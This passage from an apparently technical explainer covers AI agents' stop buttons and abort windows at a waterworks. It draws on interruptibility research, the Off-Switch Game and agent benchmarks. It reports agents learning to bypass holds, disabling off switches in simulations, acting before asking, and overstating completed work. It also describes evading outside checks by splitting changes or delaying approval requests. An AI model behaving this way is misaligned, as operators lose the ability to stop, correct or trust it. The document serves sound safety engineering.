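The abort-window inequality, D + H + N + R < W, holds in all conditions, but its five quantities change with them.

| Condition | Window (W) | Detection (D) | Decision (H) | Stop request's travel (N) | Device's response (R) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy load on computers and networks | Longer if commands have to queue | Longer, because readings arrive late | Little change | Longer if the stop request has to queue | Longer if the device finishes its batch first |
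| Greater distance | Longer by the one-way delay | Longer by the round trip if the warning comes from the device | No change | Longer by the one-way delay | No change |
| Parallel work | Ends at the earliest commit point | Longer, with more readings to compare | Longer, with more commands to judge | As long as the slowest route to any device | As long as the slowest device takes |
| Busy operator | No change | Longer | Longer | No change | No change |

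The effect of load on delay is hard to predict. *World Action Models in Real Time* (2026) notes that a robot's true delay fluctuates with the network, GPU scheduling and the length of the command queue. Engineers should therefore use the longest delay they measure under load, since an average would hide cases where the stop request arrives too late.

Distance reduces the operator's margin by twice the one-way delay it adds. If that delay is 2 seconds, W grows by 2 seconds, but D grows by 4 and N by 2, so the operator loses 4 seconds. In the earlier example, stopping a wrong valve command took 26 seconds of a 30-second window, so this delay would use up the entire 4-second margin.

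These conditions also tend to occur together. A burst main sets off many alarms at once, increases network traffic and prompts the agent to issue many commands at the same time. A stop button that works in normal operation may not work then.

### Testing the stop on real equipment

None of the robot studies above tested all four of Khan's rules, and Khan's tools only sent messages and wrote to logs. A waterworks could run a physical version of Khan's test on a spare valve, a pump that returns water to its source, and a doser filled with plain water. Sensors on the machines would replace the software log.

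| Rule | Test | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | The agent requests approval for several linked commands at once | Any valve or motor moves before the decision |
| Rejection | The operator rejects the valve command | The valve's position changes afterwards |
| Resumption | The software pauses or crashes just after dosing, then resumes | The meter shows more than one dose |
| Cancellation and time-outs | The operator presses stop, or a time limit expires, at a random moment | Anything starts to move after the console reports a stop |

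The engineers should also record the time from the stop request to the last movement, as the OpenZilo test did, and the position each machine stopped in. A run should count as a failure if it leaves the main closed and the pump off, even if everything stopped quickly. They should repeat the tests with full queues, with a broken link, and with a second agent doing part of the job.

It takes about 300 trials without a failure to show with 95 per cent confidence that a stop request fails less than once in 100 attempts. For a valve that takes a minute to close and a minute to reopen, that is about ten hours of testing for each condition.

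## Whether an AI agent leaves its abort window usable

A stop button can pass every test and still be of little use if the agent usually acts before anyone has reason to press it. The agent chooses when to issue a command, which tool to use and whether to ask first. If training has made it favour actions that nobody can interrupt, the waterworks' 30-second hold protects less than it seems to.

An agent with no wish to survive may still bypass its abort window if it has learned that commands sent through the hold succeed less often than commands sent another way.

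### Learning from interruptions

A reinforcement learning agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards and gradually favours the actions that earn more. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 1 for carrying in a box from outside and 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors. On half of its outdoor trips it rains, and staff shut the robot down and carry it inside to keep it dry. The average reward for an outdoor trip falls to about 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors.

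Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if interruptions during training do not bias what it eventually learns. Its behaviour must approach the best behaviour for a world in which nobody will interrupt it again. The definition does not cover whether the stop works, because an override can halt any agent.

Whether an agent meets the definition depends on how it updates its estimates. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard methods, both keep a table of the estimated value, Q, of each action in each state. After an action earns reward r and leads to a new state, they move the old estimate towards a target:

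Q-learning target = r + γ × (highest Q in the new state)

Sarsa target = r + γ × (Q of the action actually taken in the new state)

When the factor γ is below 1, it reduces the weight of later rewards. An invented waterworks case, with γ set to 1, shows the difference. The agent can submit a valve command to the hold, then let it run for a reward of 1 or cancel it for a reward of 0. It also has a maintenance tool that skips the hold and earns 0.9. Operators force the agent to cancel half of the held commands.

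Q-learning assigns a value of 1 to submitting a command, because it uses the value of the best next action, which is to let the command run. Sarsa assigns it 0.5, the average of the outcomes that actually followed, and so learns to use the maintenance tool. Orseau and Armstrong prove that ordinary Sarsa fails in a similar two-state example. They fix Sarsa by updating with an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the one the operator forced.

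The proof for Q-learning needs several assumptions:

- There are finitely many states, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
- Rewards are bounded, and the learning steps shrink at a suitable rate.
- The agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, while increasingly choosing the one it values most.
- Each interruption takes effect only with some probability, which rises to 1 as training continues.

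A real waterworks breaks the first assumption, because nobody can return to the state before customers drank overdosed water. The last assumption is also a problem, because under one schedule that Orseau and Armstrong allow, the agent could still ignore about 7 per cent of stop requests after a million steps. That may be acceptable in a simulator, but not for an emergency stop, which has to work every time.

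The result also depends on how the software records a stop. In the waterworks case, it records that the agent took the action "cancel". If the controller instead silently drops the command, the software records "let it run" followed by no reward, and a Q-learning agent will also learn to avoid the hold.

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extends the Q-learning result to other kinds of override and shows that an agent's response to an override depends on the objective its training method optimises. Methods that directly maximise total reward take interruptions into account. In small simulations, some learning methods produced agents that disabled their off switch and others did not. Developers usually train language models by adjusting them directly towards higher reward, so the Q-learning guarantee probably does not cover these models.

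An agent may still behave badly after an interruption even if it has learned nothing harmful from interruptions. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (Conrad, Panda and colleagues, 2026) simulated drones whose navigation software keeps a running memory of the traffic around them. When a supervisor temporarily took over, the memory filled with the results of manoeuvres the software had not chosen, and the risk of collision rose after it regained control. The paper's best redesign, which feeds information about the interruption into the memory, cut these collisions by 74 per cent. Before letting its agent resume, the waterworks should similarly tell it which commands an operator has cancelled.

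### The Off-Switch Game

Under safe interruptibility, an agent ignores stops when it learns, on the assumption that its reward is already correct. But an operator may press stop because the agent has chosen the wrong valve, which is useful information for the agent. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a robot that treats the stop as information. The robot's objective is to do whatever is best for a person, but it is uncertain what that is. It can act at once, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off, which has a value of 0.

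Suppose closing a valve is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. The person always judges correctly and stops only the harmful closures. Then:

acting at once = 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

waiting = 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The robot gains 4 by leaving the off switch alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that when the person is fully rational, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be good or bad.

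Their game has no delays. As an illustration, suppose that a justified stop arrives in time with probability q, and that waiting costs c. A late stop lets the harmful closure go ahead, so:

waiting = 2 + 4q − c

incentive to wait = 4q − c

| Situation | q | c | Incentive to wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every stop arrives in time, and waiting is free | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Most stops arrive in time | 0.8 | 1 | 2.2 |
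| Half arrive in time | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Few arrive in time | 0.2 | 1 | −0.2 |

In the last row, even an agent with ideal motives should act at once, because the person would rarely stop it in time. Anything that makes the stop less effective, such as a slow network or an inattentive operator, therefore also gives the agent less reason to wait, and improving the stop button gives it more.

The person's judgement matters just as much. If the person also blocks good closures with probability f, the incentive becomes 4q − 6f − c. If they press the button at random half the time, the incentive is 2 − 3 = −1, even when waiting loses nothing (c = 0). Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not offer its passenger a big red off switch.

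The robot must also be uncertain. If it is 99 per cent sure that the closure is good, acting is worth 9.8 and waiting 9.9, so it has no incentive to wait if the delay lowers the payoff by more than 0.1. Acting without waiting is reasonable if the robot is right 99 per cent of the time, but if it is right only 60 per cent of the time, its overconfidence makes it skip a check worth 4.

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that when the person is not fully rational, a robot needs some uncertainty to leave its off switch enabled. However, designers cannot simply keep adding uncertainty. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) points out that a robot with too much uncertainty keeps deferring and becomes too inefficient to be useful.

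The original game also covers only a single decision, and the person is the robot's only source of information about what they want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn from those sources and then decide for itself. Above all, they assume a robot that already wants what is best for the person, and they do not explain how to train one.

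### Rewards for speed and completion

A small change to the reward reverses the robot's preference. Suppose training gives 10 points whenever a valve closes, even if it is the wrong one, and none if the operator stops the command. It also deducts 1 point for waiting. Acting at once now scores 10. Waiting for an operator who stops the harmful 40 per cent of commands scores 6 − 1 = 5 on average. Waiting is still better for the waterworks, with an average value of 5 compared with 2 for acting at once.

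*Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) argues that agent development contains many incentives of this kind. Several well-known benchmarks check only the final state or answer, so an agent that correctly guesses a missing record number scores the same as one that verified it. Verifying takes extra turns, which may exceed a step limit. Companies then track completion rates and turns per task, which make an agent that asks questions look worse.

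This argument about incentives is plausible but untested here. Conrad and colleagues' drone reward penalizes every time step, as well as collisions and flying too close to other aircraft, but they did not test whether the time penalty made the drones rush. A direct test would train two otherwise identical agents, one with a reward for speed, and compare how often each bypassed a hold.

Training can also reward an agent for asking clarifying questions. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) gives a bonus for clarifying ambiguous requests but not clear ones, and scores how informative each question is. *SpeakRL* (2025) rewards only the quality of the clarifying questions and finds that the agent also completes more tasks. So training an agent to ask does not necessarily mean it completes fewer tasks.

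### Whether agents ask first

The evidence on current behaviour comes almost entirely from software tasks. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks that differ in one detail, so that the agent should act in one version and refuse or ask in the other. Across the models, agents correctly handled 80.6 per cent of the tasks where they should act and 59.1 per cent of those where they should refuse or ask. The best model got both versions right in 59.5 per cent of pairs.

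The agents were no more cautious when an action would change something. They held back correctly in 58.5 per cent of tasks that involved changes and 61.8 per cent of those that only asked for information. When the reason to stop appeared during the work, 74 per cent of the failures came after the agent had seen it in a tool's output, so a lack of warning was not the main problem in these cases.

In one task, seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. A waterworks agent with the same habit would close the main before reporting a problem with the standby pump.

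Field data look better. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that its coding agent, Claude Code, asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. About 11 per cent of the times the agent stopped itself, it did so to get approval or confirmation before acting. Anthropic trains the model to ask, but warns that it may not stop at the right moments. Only 0.8 per cent of the actions in a wider sample appeared irreversible, so the data are little guide to how agents treat an action like dosing.

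Better tools can help. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) found that when a lookup returned only the first matching record, even the newest models acted as though it were the only one. Listing every match made them act less often. If the waterworks has two valves on Mill Street, the lookup should return both.

Reminders also help if they come at the right time. Zhang (2026), in *Seen Is Set in Stone*, tested five models on a game where reading a record could permanently fix a fact the agent needed to change. Four of the models read the trap record in a quarter to three quarters of episodes. For three of those four, a one-sentence reminder in the rules removed a third to a half of these mistakes, and repeating it on every record removed most of them. GPT-4o-mini did not improve. The game is artificial, but the results suggest putting a warning such as "nobody can reverse this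 after 20 minutes" in the doser's reply to each request, not just in the agent's general instructions.

### Whether agents report how far they have got

An operator deciding whether to press stop needs to know what has already happened. Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, had agents label each message to a simulated customer with the stage of the task. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 were right more than 90 per cent of the time before acting, but only 6 to 12 per cent of the time once they had changed something but not finished. Among the five models that did worst at this stage, most wrong labels named a stage that comes before any change.

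At the waterworks, that error would lead the operator to think the abort window was still open after the valve had begun to move. Once the researchers had removed some formatting from its replies, a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, always gave the right label when it had changed something but not finished. It recognised only 48 per cent of finished tasks as finished. Missing a finished task is a safer mistake, although it could cause somebody to repeat a dose.

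Final reports have the opposite fault, in that they often overstate what the agent did. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked 12 models to review sets of files. In 68 per cent of runs, the agent did not open every file, and in 80 per cent of those it either claimed a complete review or did not mention the gap. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found that, among agents that explicitly signalled completion on one set of app-based tasks, 76 per cent of failures were false claims of success. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) found that overstated success was the largest class of false claims, at 69 per cent.

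None of this shows an intention to deceive, and Smyth and colleagues deliberately left intent out of their definition. The cause matters less to the operator than the remedy, which is to read the valve's position from its sensor rather than rely on the agent's report.

### Enforcement outside the agent

Engineers can reply that the agent's motives matter little if it cannot bypass the controls. The valve's controller applies the 30-second hold to every command, SoundGate refuses commands from a cancelled run, and the overdose interlock has its own analyser. If the utility also removes the maintenance tool from the earlier example, there is no way around the hold for the agent to learn.

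Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian tested a version of this reply on 144 simulated office and server tasks. Before each tool call, a separate program checked for missing information, confirmed the current state and looked for the user's authorisation. The table shows results for three of the seven models.

| Model | Result | No policy | Policy in the prompt | Checks outside the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
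| GPT-4o | Hazardous tasks blocked | 53% | 83% | 90% |
| | Authorised tasks completed | 79% | 4% | 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Hazardous tasks blocked | 62% | 76% | 90% |
| | Authorised tasks completed | 29% | 8% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Hazardous tasks blocked | 80% | 82% | 91% |
| | Authorised tasks completed | 46% | 63% | 92% |

The outside checks did best on both measures for all three models, and they made very different agents behave alike. Instructions in the prompt had unpredictable effects, and made GPT-4o refuse nearly everything. The test included only 24 authorised tasks, so each one counts for about 4 percentage points. The authorisation check also used a language model, which can make mistakes.

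This is good evidence for putting the checks outside the agent, but the agent still controls what reaches them. It can divide a large change into small ones. If the utility requires approval for any increase in chlorine above 10 per cent, ten increases of exactly 10 per cent raise the dose to about 2.6 times its original level without any approval. A limit on the total change in an hour would prevent this.

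The agent also chooses when to ask for approval. In the invented reactor, operators must restore the cooling within 10.8 minutes. If an agent detects the failure after 1 minute but tries other repairs first and asks only at 10.5 minutes, the operator has 18 seconds left. The agent has still asked for approval as the rules require, and its commands would pass every check.

The remedy is to take part of that choice away from the agent. A conventional program can alert the operator when the temperature reaches a set level, even if the agent hasn't requested a decision. The utility can also log how much time remains before the commit point each time the agent does request one. In the earlier valve example, a successful stop took 26 seconds. If the agent's requests regularly leave less time than that, the operator is only being informed of its decisions.
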